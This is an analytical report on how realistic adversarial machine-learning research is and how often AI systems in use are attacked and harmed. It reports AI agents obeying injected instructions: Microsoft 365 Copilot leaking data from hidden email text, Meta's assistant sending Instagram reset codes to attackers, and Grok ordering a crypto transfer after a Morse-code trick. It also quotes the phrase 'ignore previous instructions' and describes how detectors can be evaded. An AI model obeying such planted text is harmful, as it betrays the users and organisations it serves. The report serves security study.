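Grosse and colleagues point out that most of the papers fall in the range that respondents reported least often, apart from the highest range. However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more. In total, the last three rows cover 24.1% of respondents, whose systems allowed enough queries for ten of the 11 attacks. The typical research assumption therefore held for a substantial minority of systems, though not for most.

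Poisoning research looked less realistic. Most of the poisoning papers in the comparison assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, which is more access than most attackers have. Among respondents, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said anybody could. But more than 40% of those who kept their training data closed had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker might have tampered with it first. In the later experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, so some attacks need far less access than the older papers assumed.

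The survey has several weaknesses. Respondents reported on their own systems, and most worked for companies based in Europe or North America. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online groups. The results describe an earlier generation of systems, because respondents answered between April and July 2023 and the researchers left out people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT.

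Respondents who knew more about security did not restrict access to their systems noticeably more. This suggests that companies restrict access mainly for reasons other than security, perhaps commercial ones, and could reopen it without considering attacks. Grosse and colleagues argue that a security assessment shouldn't depend on settings that are so easy to change.

### Generous to attackers, strict with defenders

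In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that unrealistic assumptions have held back the development of defences. They say reviewers accept attacks that assume extraordinary access, but expect a defence to be nearly perfect and to sit inside the model. In their view, reviewers don't count ordinary security measures, such as monitoring who is querying the model, as defences.

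One example from Eykholt and colleagues is a published attack on a model that flags hospital staff who look at patient records without good reason. The attack assumes that a nurse or doctor knows the model's inner workings and makes extra record requests to avoid being flagged. In the version with partial knowledge, the attacker knows roughly 30% of a week's requests, or nearly 25,000. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 a week. The estimate is rough because one patient may generate several requests, but even ten times as many would be far fewer than the attack assumes. An employee who could see nearly 25,000 requests a week would be a serious problem for the hospital even if it didn't use machine learning.

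Researchers tested how easily an attack could be detected while the attacker was still probing the model. A black-box attack on an image classifier that had been trained to resist such attacks succeeded in all 100 trials, using about 72 queries on average. Successive queries were nearly identical, so the researchers added a detector that compared each query with the previous 50. The attack then succeeded before being detected in only 13 of 100 trials.

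An attacker who knows about the detector can send harmless queries between probes. When there were more than 35 rounds of these, the attack succeeded almost every time. Several accounts working together might also avoid detection. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the attacker has to guess how far back the detector looks, that a wrong guess triggers detection, and that the extra queries take time and money. This kind of monitoring would probably deter or delay many attackers, but a patient one could still succeed.

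The paper's real cases partly weaken its argument. Eykholt and colleagues describe four successful or possible attacks on commercial and government systems. Three of the systems let outsiders query the model freely. In the fourth case, a badly configured server at the face recognition company Clearview AI exposed source code and credentials that an attacker could have used to obtain the model. The assumptions they call too generous were therefore true of these systems. Four cases can't show how common such access is, particularly since easy access is probably why researchers and criminals got as far as they did.

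For some older kinds of classifier, little has changed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still describes gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors as impractical, because outsiders can neither see inside a deployed detector nor query it. These attacks rely on calculating how each small change to an input would affect the model's error. However, the paper relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim that there have been no real cases, so it isn't independent evidence that attackers haven't used these attacks since 2022.

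### Has the gap narrowed for language-model agents?

An agent that answers email has to read messages from strangers, so an attacker needs only the user's address. Many of the objections to older research don't apply here, because the attacker doesn't need a copy of the model, access to its training data or permission to query it.

The attacker also needs less technical skill. Bullwinkel, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 of Microsoft's generative AI products, and one of their main lessons is that an attacker doesn't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. Simple methods may be enough against a language model, so real attackers' preference for them is a weaker reason to doubt the research than it once was.

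An attacker usually gets no feedback from the victim's agent but can practise elsewhere. Many agents run on models that anyone can pay to use, and attacks that work on one model often work on others. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks that had worked on the most resistant models succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on other models.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's email and files. An outsider could send an email containing hidden instructions and make Copilot leak data from the user's session, without the user clicking on anything. The attack got past a filter for prompt injection, a check on links and a restriction on where data could go. The security group Aim Labs discovered the flaw, Microsoft fixed it, and nobody found signs that criminals had used it.

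The software around a model can even make attacks easier. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested an agent called OpenClaw on a real server with working email, chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of 169 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. All 15 attacks through group chats worked on every model, and they made up most of the roughly 18 attacks that succeeded against the most resistant one. The agent acted on requests from chat members whose identity nobody had verified. A rule about whose messages count as instructions could fix this, though a better model might not.

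Zhao and colleagues then added a filter on what the agent read and a check on each action before it took effect. With one of the models, this stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded and interrupted only 1% of the agent's actions in ordinary work. But they designed the defence for these attacks, and an attacker who adapted to it might succeed much more often.

### Permissions and people

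Companies rely heavily on controls over what an agent may do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 59 academic papers with 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen products let users restrict what the agent could reach, 15 asked for approval of individual actions, and 14 let users write rules. Two defences from the research literature appeared in none of the products. One checks each action against the user's original request, and the other labels data by how far the agent should trust it. Tests of these defences may be useful for future products, but they provide little evidence about the security of current ones.

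Human approval is only useful if people pay attention. Wang and colleagues note that a single programming task can produce dozens of approval requests, and compare these requests to browser security warnings, which they say users click through more than 90% of the time. A laboratory test without human approval overstates the risk if the user reads every request, but is about right if the user approves everything.

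*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports even tighter limits in a survey of 86 agents in use or on trial. About 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 52% mainly served a company's own employees. In 16 of 20 more detailed case studies, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Some agents could only read data, not change it. They can't delete a database but may still leak what they read, and 69% of all surveyed agents retrieved confidential data. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks. Companies may have loosened these limits since.

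Test designers sometimes remove a safeguard on purpose. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions, often because the model did not act on vague payment requests. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification. This makes sense for comparing defences, since no defence can lower a success rate of zero. But a bank whose agent asks before it pays should expect an attack success rate closer to zero than to the published rates.

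A test may also deliver the attack by a different route from the one a real attacker would use. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models the same malicious text both in the results returned by a software tool and in the description of what the tool does. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through results and 74.6% through descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was safer on one route was less safe on the other. For the median model, testing only the results understated the worse of the two rates by just 1.4 percentage points, but a company that installs tools from outside suppliers can't know in advance whether the gap for its model is much larger.

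Researchers have paid much less attention to the controls that companies depend on. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (August 2026) reviews 85 papers on agent security. About 66% concern the perception layer, where information enters the agent, and fewer than 5% concern the action layer, where the agent acts on it. Only 3.5% cover agents that run code. Tests of agents have therefore become a better guide to whether an attacker can get malicious text to a model and make the model follow it, but they are still a weak guide to whether permissions and human checks will prevent the resulting harm.

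### Planning for attackers who have not yet appeared

Researchers who prefer worst-case tests have a good answer to much of this criticism. Attackers use simple methods today because those methods work, but they may switch if defenders block those methods or someone publishes a tool that makes a harder attack easy. Eykholt and colleagues quote an influential earlier paper that calls it "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". On this view, a defence that relies on lazy or ignorant attackers will fail when it is most needed.

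Apruzzese and colleagues agree that researchers may assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, but they disagree about what companies should do with the results. A company should weigh the cost of a defence against the likelihood of an attack and the damage it would do. But records of past attacks give little idea of how likely a new kind of attack is.

The risk of waiting for real attacks before adding defenses may depend on how quickly a defender could respond and whether the damage could be reversed. If a new trick gets spam past a filter, the company can retrain the filter after the first wave, and users will have seen some unwanted posts. Waiting is much riskier with an agent that can transfer money or delete files, because the first successful attack may do permanent damage. Poisoned training data is also hard to deal with afterwards, since a company may have to find it and train the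 model again.

The burden of preparing matters too. Google could replace Gmail's file-type model without waiting for criminals to exploit it, and requiring approval for large payments is a small burden even if no attack ever comes. The possibility of a future attacker is a weaker argument for a burdensome defence, because one can always imagine an attacker strong enough to justify it.

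## How often are systems in use attacked?

In 2026, researchers published large-scale counts of text planted to influence AI systems. They found hidden instructions in roughly one in 1,400 résumés, and attacks on coding agents in about one in 3.3 million posts on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. For older kinds of attack, such as evasion and poisoning, the evidence is one month of a company's logs, some small surveys, and collections of news stories and software flaws. None of these gives a rate of attack. Nearly all the counts are low, but many would also be low if attacks were common but people didn't notice or report them.

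### Logs from a phishing detector

The company that runs a detector can see attempts that never reach the news. The phishing detector mentioned earlier uses several image classifiers to recognise logos, login forms and copies of well-known pages. It gives each page a confidence score and sends the doubtful ones to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues searched its records for July 2022, covering only the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most often. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain.

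Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of about 4,600 uncertain pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages they set aside had confused the detector for other reasons, such as a logo too new to be in its training data. Among the 100, the most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). Another 16 left out the company's name. Some pages combined several tricks, and none showed signs that the changes had been calculated. The researchers point out that they could not be certain how any page was made without asking the attacker.

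At the same rate, all 9,174 uncertain pages would include about 200 evasive ones. This figure doesn't estimate how many pages evaded the detector that month, because a page that fooled it completely would have received a confident score and never reached an analyst. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, and a calculated change can be too small to see. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but weak evidence that they use nothing else.

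### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover attacks that companies don't make public. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. The paper gives no incident rate, but its results suggest that most of these organisations couldn't have supplied one. Their security engineers mostly had no means of detecting or responding to attacks on machine learning systems. Of the 25 organisations that gave a valid answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

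One security analyst told the interviewers that the main threats were malware and targeted phishing, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". An analyst with no way to detect such attacks might well say this even if they were happening.

The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. The researchers think poisoning may have stood out because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive remarks in 2016. Academic priorities were different, since 52% of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed dealt with evasion. Neither figure measures how often the attacks occur. The interview sample was also unusual, with ten cybersecurity organisations and no startups.

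Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and eight of these had experienced more than four. When the researchers asked what had happened, only five people (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power, and nine gave no usable details.

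Even some of those five are doubtful. Two concerned self-driving cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this deliberately. A third was a vague remark about systems retrained to give false outputs. The clearest case was a form of poisoning that required no technical skill. Workers who labeled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

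The figure of five could also be too low. Later in the questionnaire, one respondent mentioned that users had been testing which comments the company's spam models would catch and sharing the results. This is an attempt at evasion, but the respondent reported it under a question about privacy attacks, and it isn't among the five. Some of the nine unusable replies may also have been about real attacks.

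Grosse and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and online groups. Nine of those they approached declined because they knew too little, had not been exposed to the topic or thought it irrelevant to their work, so respondents may have had more experience of attacks than most. Even with a random sample of 139, the true share could be anywhere between about 1% and 8%. The question also covered any past experience, so the answers can't give a yearly attack rate.

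### Incident databases

Journalists, users and researchers submit reports of harm involving AI to the AI Incident Database, which is public. In August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports, Apruzzese and colleagues found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The search probably missed some attacks, because few journalists use these terms. A journalist writing about somebody who wore a mask to claim another person's unemployment benefit would more likely call it fraud.

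By March 2026, the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). The number of reports had more than tripled since the search, but this doesn't show that attacks had tripled, because the database also covers accidents and misjudgements, such as a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest to which face recognition contributed. It has optional labels, including one for the attacker's intent, but contributors fill them in inconsistently, so counting the attacks would require reading the reports.

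Other collections have similar problems. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated) compares nine collections as of July 2026. The table shows five of them.

| Collection | Entries | Where the entries come from |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's AI incidents monitor | over 16,600 | News and research papers |
| Huntr, where researchers report software flaws | over 2,300 | Registered users |
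| AI Incident Database | over 1,500 | News and research papers |
| Incidents that Grosse and colleagues published in 2024 | 32 | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE's case studies | 31 | News and research papers |

The largest collections cover much more than attacks, and the two smallest can't show how common attacks are. Grosse and colleagues' 32 incidents are useful because anonymity lets victims speak freely. But calculating an attack rate would also require knowing how many organisations could have reported an incident and what period the reports cover.

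Even the size of a collection can be hard to establish. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on the website of another database, AVID, but Bieringer and colleagues list it as having more than 1,500 entries. The two teams may have counted different things, or AVID may have added many records between the counts.

A count of "incidents" may consist mostly of flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, collected 7,714 records to check a well-known ranking of security risks. They help lead the project that publishes the ranking at OWASP, a non-profit that issues security guidance. They could label 6,639 of the records, and 6,297 of these came from public databases of software vulnerabilities. An entry in such a database announces a flaw, often with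 a fix, whether or not attackers have used it. Of all the labelled records, 2,394 fell outside the ranking's categories, for example because they concerned biased hiring tools.

Prompt injection came first in a vote by about 29 practitioners but 12th in the incident data, though the latter rank is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 4th to 18th. Lambros and Wilson suggest it ranked lower in the incident data because developers actively defend against it, so few successful attacks become public. The type of record may matter as much, because a vulnerability database suits flaws that can be repaired in a particular version of a program, whereas prompt injection is a general weakness of language models. Prompt injection remains at the top of OWASP's published list for 2026, which gives the vote three times the weight of the incident data. The list therefore mainly reflects expert judgement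 rather than observed attacks.

### Did Gartner's forecast come true?

Gartner forecast in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. Checking this properly would require the total number of cyberattacks in 2022 and the number that used these methods. None of the sources above gives either figure.

These findings give good reasons to doubt the forecast. If nearly a third of all cyberattacks had used these methods, one would expect more than eight search results in a database of 1,600 reports and more than five descriptions from 139 practitioners. Phishers also had an obvious reason to use adversarial examples against an image classifier, but the researchers found no sign in the phishing logs that they did.

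In the practitioner survey, 15 people described their incident clearly enough to classify, and five of them (33%) described attacks on machine learning. Citing this figure as the share of all cyberattacks that target machine learning would be misleading, because Grosse and colleagues asked only about AI systems. The figure leaves out attacks on the respondents' email, websites and payment systems.

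On the usual meaning of "adversarial example", the forecast was almost certainly far too high. Spammers have long worded their messages to get past filters, many of which use machine learning. If every such message counted as an adversarial example, the share might well exceed 30%, but it probably would have done so in 2020 too, so the forecast would not have predicted a change.

### Hidden instructions on the web

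Prompt injection is easier to count than most attacks because the attacker often has to leave the injected text where others can find it. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", across 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then excluded matching pages that only discussed the subject, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. These pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

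Site operators had placed about 81% of these injections themselves. The researchers added examples from two search services for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387, and sorted them by purpose. The largest group was meant to make the AI system produce garbage, such as random numbers. Thousands of others were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, or to expose automated visitors by asking them to include a particular word in their reply. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's own instructions.

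A notice that tells a scraper not to copy a page works against the scraper's owner, but the website may be entitled to refuse, so whether the notice is an attack depends on whose interests one considers. Counting all 15,387 injections as attacks would put publishers protecting their articles in the same category as people trying to steal passwords.

The researchers also tested the injections on 13 models summarising web pages. The models complied at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when they received the page with its structure intact. The crawl can't show whether any AI system in use read the pages or followed the injected instructions.

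Google also searched Common Crawl, first for known phrases, then with its Gemini model, and finally with human reviewers. In a 2026 blog post, it reported finding pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and requests that AI systems stay away. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the user's files, which it thought unlikely to work. This is consistent with Google Threat Intelligence Group's February report, which included no direct attacks on frontier models.

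Google also reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no absolute numbers. The increase could easily be chance if it was from 25 pages to 33, but not if it was from 25,000 to 33,000. Common Crawl also omits most social media, where Google says people have seen prompt injections too.

Press coverage exaggerated these findings. AI News (2026) wrote that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed this to Google's researchers. The researchers had found text that might hijack an agent, but their post doesn't describe any agent obeying it.

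Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security vendor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint found the same wording on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools, but people copying popular phrases from each other could also explain it. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, including the pranks and the copyright notices.

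### Attacks on coding agents

Some projects on GitHub use AI agents to sort bug reports, review proposed changes and run tests. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to these agents. They examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments, mostly from June to September 2026, and confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text addressed to AI. In two thirds of them, projects were giving instructions to their own agents. Another 43 were attacks, and 19 of those were attempts to steal passwords or other secrets that an agent could reach. Both researchers work for Radware, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, although their main result is that attacks are rare.

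The study also shows that automatic counts can be badly wrong. Language models labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but a manual check confirmed only 32 of them. The other 11 attacks were among items the models had labelled as something else. A vendor relying on the models alone would have reported about 24 times as many attacks as there were.

The attacks were few but often carefully targeted. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects belonging to six large technology companies or their subsidiaries, and four of those targeted a single Google project. In nine cases, the attacker named the agent's tools or settings, and so had evidently studied how the project used the agent. Some of the attackers may have been researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that security testers favour and the typical attacker's account was almost three years old.

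The number of attacks did not clearly rise over the four months. There were 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, and a single account posted 11 of the June attacks on one day. Over the same period, the rate of all hidden text addressed to AI more than doubled, mainly because more projects were using hidden text to instruct their own agents. Counting all such text as prompt injection would have wrongly shown a surge in attacks.

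The rate of one in 3.3 million understates the danger to a project that uses agents, because agents never see most posts. If they read 1% of posts and those included every attack, the rate per post read would be one in 33,000. The census also left out private projects and attacks in visible text. It missed many comments because it took them from an archive that holds only a small part of GitHub's recent activity.

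### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants try this kind of manipulation far more often. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. They flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, for text hidden from human readers, for example in white letters on a white page. One of the researchers works for hireEZ, which now uses their detectors.

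The study counts all hidden text in résumés as prompt injection, but more than 90% of cases contained only keywords, such as extra skills. An applicant who hides "project management" in white letters is trying to deceive the software without giving it an instruction. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions, which is what this report means by prompt injection.

The share of résumés with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Applicants were hiding keywords before employers commonly used language models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the 2024 rise. That may be right, but the figures cover all hidden text, so they don't show that hidden instructions became more common.

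| Where researchers looked | Items examined | Hidden or AI-directed text | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 1.2 billion | 12,075 injections (10 per million) | Theft of secrets or instructions: 13, in a larger collection |
| GitHub posts | 142.7 million | 2,281 (16 per million) | Attacks: 43 (0.3 per million) |
| Résumés | 196,682 | 2,030 (about 10,000 per million) | Hidden instructions: about 140 (about 700 per million) |

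Hidden instructions were more than 2,000 times as common in résumés as attacks were in GitHub posts. Part of the difference comes from the denominators, since employers may well screen résumés with software, while most GitHub posts aren't screened this way. Motive probably matters too, since an applicant could gain a job with little risk and only a word processor, while most people who post on GitHub have no reason to attack the project. A single incidence rate for prompt injection would therefore mean very little.

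### What a low count can mean

A low count of recorded attacks may mean that attackers rarely try, that defenders fail to notice, or that victims don't report them. A company can estimate how many attacks it misses by planting known attacks in its own system and counting how many its monitoring catches. If it catches 20% of the planted attacks and records ten real ones in a month, the true number is probably nearer 50. This assumes that real attacks are about as easy to spot as the planted ones, which is doubtful if the attackers are more skilful than the testers.

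Two detectors can also be used to estimate what both have missed. Zhang and colleagues ran two on the same 62,029 résumés and checked samples of the results by hand. Their figures imply that both detectors correctly flagged about 517 résumés, that the first alone found another 166, and that the second alone found another 41. If the detectors miss things independently of each other, the number that both missed is:

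Missed by both = found only by the first × found only by the second ÷ found by both

= 166 × 41 ÷ 517 ≈ 13

On this estimate, the detectors together found nearly everything. But both used the same language model and looked for text that a person can't see, so they may well miss the same tricks. If they do, the true number missed is higher than 13.

Reading a random sample of unflagged items avoids this assumption but takes a lot of work. The researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found no hidden text. Finding no cases in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean about 1,800 missed résumés, more than twice as many as the detectors had found. A sample of several thousand would give a much more precise estimate.

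None of these methods can reveal attacks that victims know about but hide. Krawczyk and colleagues write that many attacks go unreported or are discovered only after a system is in use, which is plausible, but they do not estimate how many. Bieringer and colleagues note that most incident databases rely on third-party press articles and contain few reports from affected organisations. Companies have little reason to tell journalists about successful attacks, such as those that fool a fraud detector.

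Researchers could measure how many attacks go unreported by asking a defined group of companies, in confidence, about attacks during a particular year and checking how many had become public. If the companies described 50 attacks and the databases contained two of them, underreporting would explain most of the low count. New reporting duties could provide another test. If reports jumped as soon as a duty took effect, the earlier figures were probably low because victims had kept quiet, since attackers would have no reason to become more active on that date.

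These problems affect the GitHub census less than the other counts because Nakibly and Babo searched the posts directly and didn't rely on victims to notice or report attacks. Its low figure is therefore fairly good evidence that few people were attacking agents with hidden text in public posts during those months. Outsiders can't conduct a similar census of distillation or privacy attacks because only the company that runs the model sees the queries. The public figures for those attacks are the ones companies choose to release, such as Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges.

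## How much harm have attacks caused?

The documented losses from attacks on machine learning systems are mostly small. They include thefts of a few thousand dollars through face recognition, a loss of perhaps $30,000 to $40,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet, and the hijacking of about 20,000 Instagram accounts. One much larger figure in the research literature, $77 million, is the face value of fake invoices rather than money anybody lost. Nobody has a credible total, and a record of small losses is weak evidence about how much damage a rare attack could do.

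### What counts as harm

An attack has caused harm if somebody lost money, had private data exposed, suffered an injury or couldn't use a service. Krawczyk and colleagues describe a stricter test from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. It requires a victim, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and what the system did. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, accepts any "alleged harm or near-harm".

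Much of what people cite as harm fails the stricter test. They often cite a flaw's severity rating, which describes the damage the flaw could do, whether or not any criminal ever uses it. In July 2026 the company Manifold Security showed that a malicious browser extension could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read a user's email and documents. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, Manifold rated the flaw "high", or "critical" if the user had let the assistant act without asking. The four teams that "just broke AI agents", in the words of the article's headline, were all research teams.

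Summaries can also make demonstrations look like losses. The OECD's AI incidents monitor includes *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI Agents* (2026). This entry's summary describes flaws that Capsule Security discovered and Microsoft and Salesforce patched, but names no organisation that lost data. A similar entry, *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026), concerns researchers at Zenity Labs, who found that a malicious calendar invitation could make the browser give away files and passwords. The verb "enables" is more accurate than "lead to" in the first title. Some of the Comet weaknesses remained after the patches, so the risk was real, but this is still evidence that an attack was feasible rather than that one caused harm.

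### Fraud against face recognition

The $77 million figure comes from Raff, Benaroch and Farris's *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), a paper otherwise sceptical about the danger. They reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks and argued that most companies can manage the risk without training models to resist them. In one of the eight, criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a face check on a Chinese government platform. Raff and colleagues write that the criminals invoiced the government and that "$77 million was fraudulently obtained".

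Lan (2021) gives a different, earlier account, based on information from Shanghai prosecutors. The article, *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, covers the black market in defeating face recognition for the Xinhua Daily Telegraph. It explains that the gang used the face check to register shell companies, which then issued fake tax invoices for other people totalling more than 500 million yuan, including tax. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, which relied on Lan's article, correctly reported that the invoices "were valued at" US$76.2 million.

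The buyer of a fake invoice typically uses it to claim an expense that never occurred and so pays less tax, which saves the buyer only part of the invoice's face value. If each invoice had saved its buyer 10% of the face value, the state would have lost 50 million yuan, or about $7.6 million. The 10% is invented, because Lan gives neither the lost tax nor the gang's income. The evidence for the attack is much better than the evidence for the loss. Lan quotes a suspect who explained how the gang animated the photos and fed the video to the check in place of the camera's picture. Yuan (2021), who covered a later press conference by the prosecutors, reports that those involved faced criminal liability for misusing personal data.

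Smaller cases can give firmer figures for harm. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who used face-swapping software to get into 23 people's accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan, about 700 yuan per victim, and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. The summary is AI-generated, so the court's judgment would be a better source, but it ties the loss to a specific number of accounts. The man had also bought the personal data of 1.95 million people. Counting all of them as victims of the attack would be a mistake, because their data was already on sale before it.

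Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* reports a similar case in Changsha, in which a thief stole about 10 million won, or several thousand dollars. A judge explained that the thief had reset victims' payment passwords with AI-generated face images and authentication codes. The face images alone were apparently not enough, so one can't attribute the whole loss to the failure of face recognition.

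Some frauds involve face recognition without causing the model to make an error. ICAC's *Eight months’ jail for beating facial recognition system*, a statement from Hong Kong's anti-corruption agency, describes a wage fraud of more than HK$250,000 (about US$32,000) on a building site. A foreman arranged for one man's face to replace the registered pictures of six workers, and that man scanned his face to record their attendance. The model correctly matched his face to the registered pictures, so a more accurate model would not have prevented the fraud.

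### Agents with confirmed victims

In the best-documented compromise of an AI agent, attackers got Meta's AI support assistant to help them reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. The attacks ran from about 17 April 2026 until early June. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the attackers asked the assistant to send a verification code to their own email address. The method worked only on accounts without two-factor authentication (a second check at login).

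Meta reported 20,225 people affected in its filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*. This is strong evidence, since a company has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own breach to a regulator. What happened to each of those people is less clear. Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the flaw was used to "potentially compromise" 37 accounts there. Attackers who took over an account could read its private messages and see the owner's date of birth, but Meta said it did not know what they had looked at. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), citing the New York Times, gives a higher figure of about 34,000 people affected, roughly 20,000 of whom had their accounts compromised.

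Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the financial loss. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the hackers claimed to have taken short, desirable account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. That figure comes from the hackers, who may never have sold the names, and Meta later secured the accounts. Hackers also briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force, and the harm from this is hard to measure in money.

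Meta says that the AI tool "worked properly" and that, because of a bug elsewhere, the software did not check whether the email address belonged to the account holder. This is still an attack on a machine learning system, because people manipulated the assistant into acting against the users' interests. But if Meta is right, the remedy was an ordinary software check, which would have been more reliable than making the model harder to persuade.

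In a second case, in 2026, an X user induced Grok, the platform's chatbot, to order a transfer of 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token, from a wallet linked to Grok's account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* records that the user reportedly asked Grok to translate a Morse code message containing the transfer instruction and pass it to a trading bot called Bankr. Bankr carried out the transfer. AMBCrypto attributes the loss to the AI's behaviour rather than to a flaw in the code, so this is a clearer failure of the model than the Instagram case.

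The tokens were worth about $174,000 according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, and between $155,000 and $200,000 according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. A Bankr developer said that 80% of the funds had come back. If so, the lasting loss was between $31,000 and $40,000. The attacker may have kept some of that by agreement, as an informal reward for finding the flaw. It is also unclear who the victim was, because Bankr created the wallet automatically and says that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet.

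### Harm without a price, and flaws without a victim

Microsoft's chatbot Tay caused harm when users taught it to post offensive remarks, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Raff and colleagues point out that Microsoft let Tay learn from live Twitter posts with no human approving the updates. They argue that having someone review the updates would have cost little compared with the damage to Microsoft's reputation. This is very plausible, but they give no figure for either.

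The paper's eight cases exclude Tay because Twitter users attacked it by hand, without calculating anything. That makes sense for a paper on whether companies need specially hardened models, but it makes the cases a poor sample of harm. The Instagram and Grok attackers also only typed requests, so a review with the same rule would have excluded both attacks.

Even so, the eight cases involve very little harm. Three are academic experiments on translation, face recognition and voice recognition. In three more, somebody found a weakness in a commercial system and reported it. In the seventh, Google accused Microsoft's search engine in 2011 of copying its results. Microsoft denied it, and there was little visible effect on Google's market share. Raff and colleagues state a financial loss only for the last case, the Shanghai fraud, and their figure is wrong.

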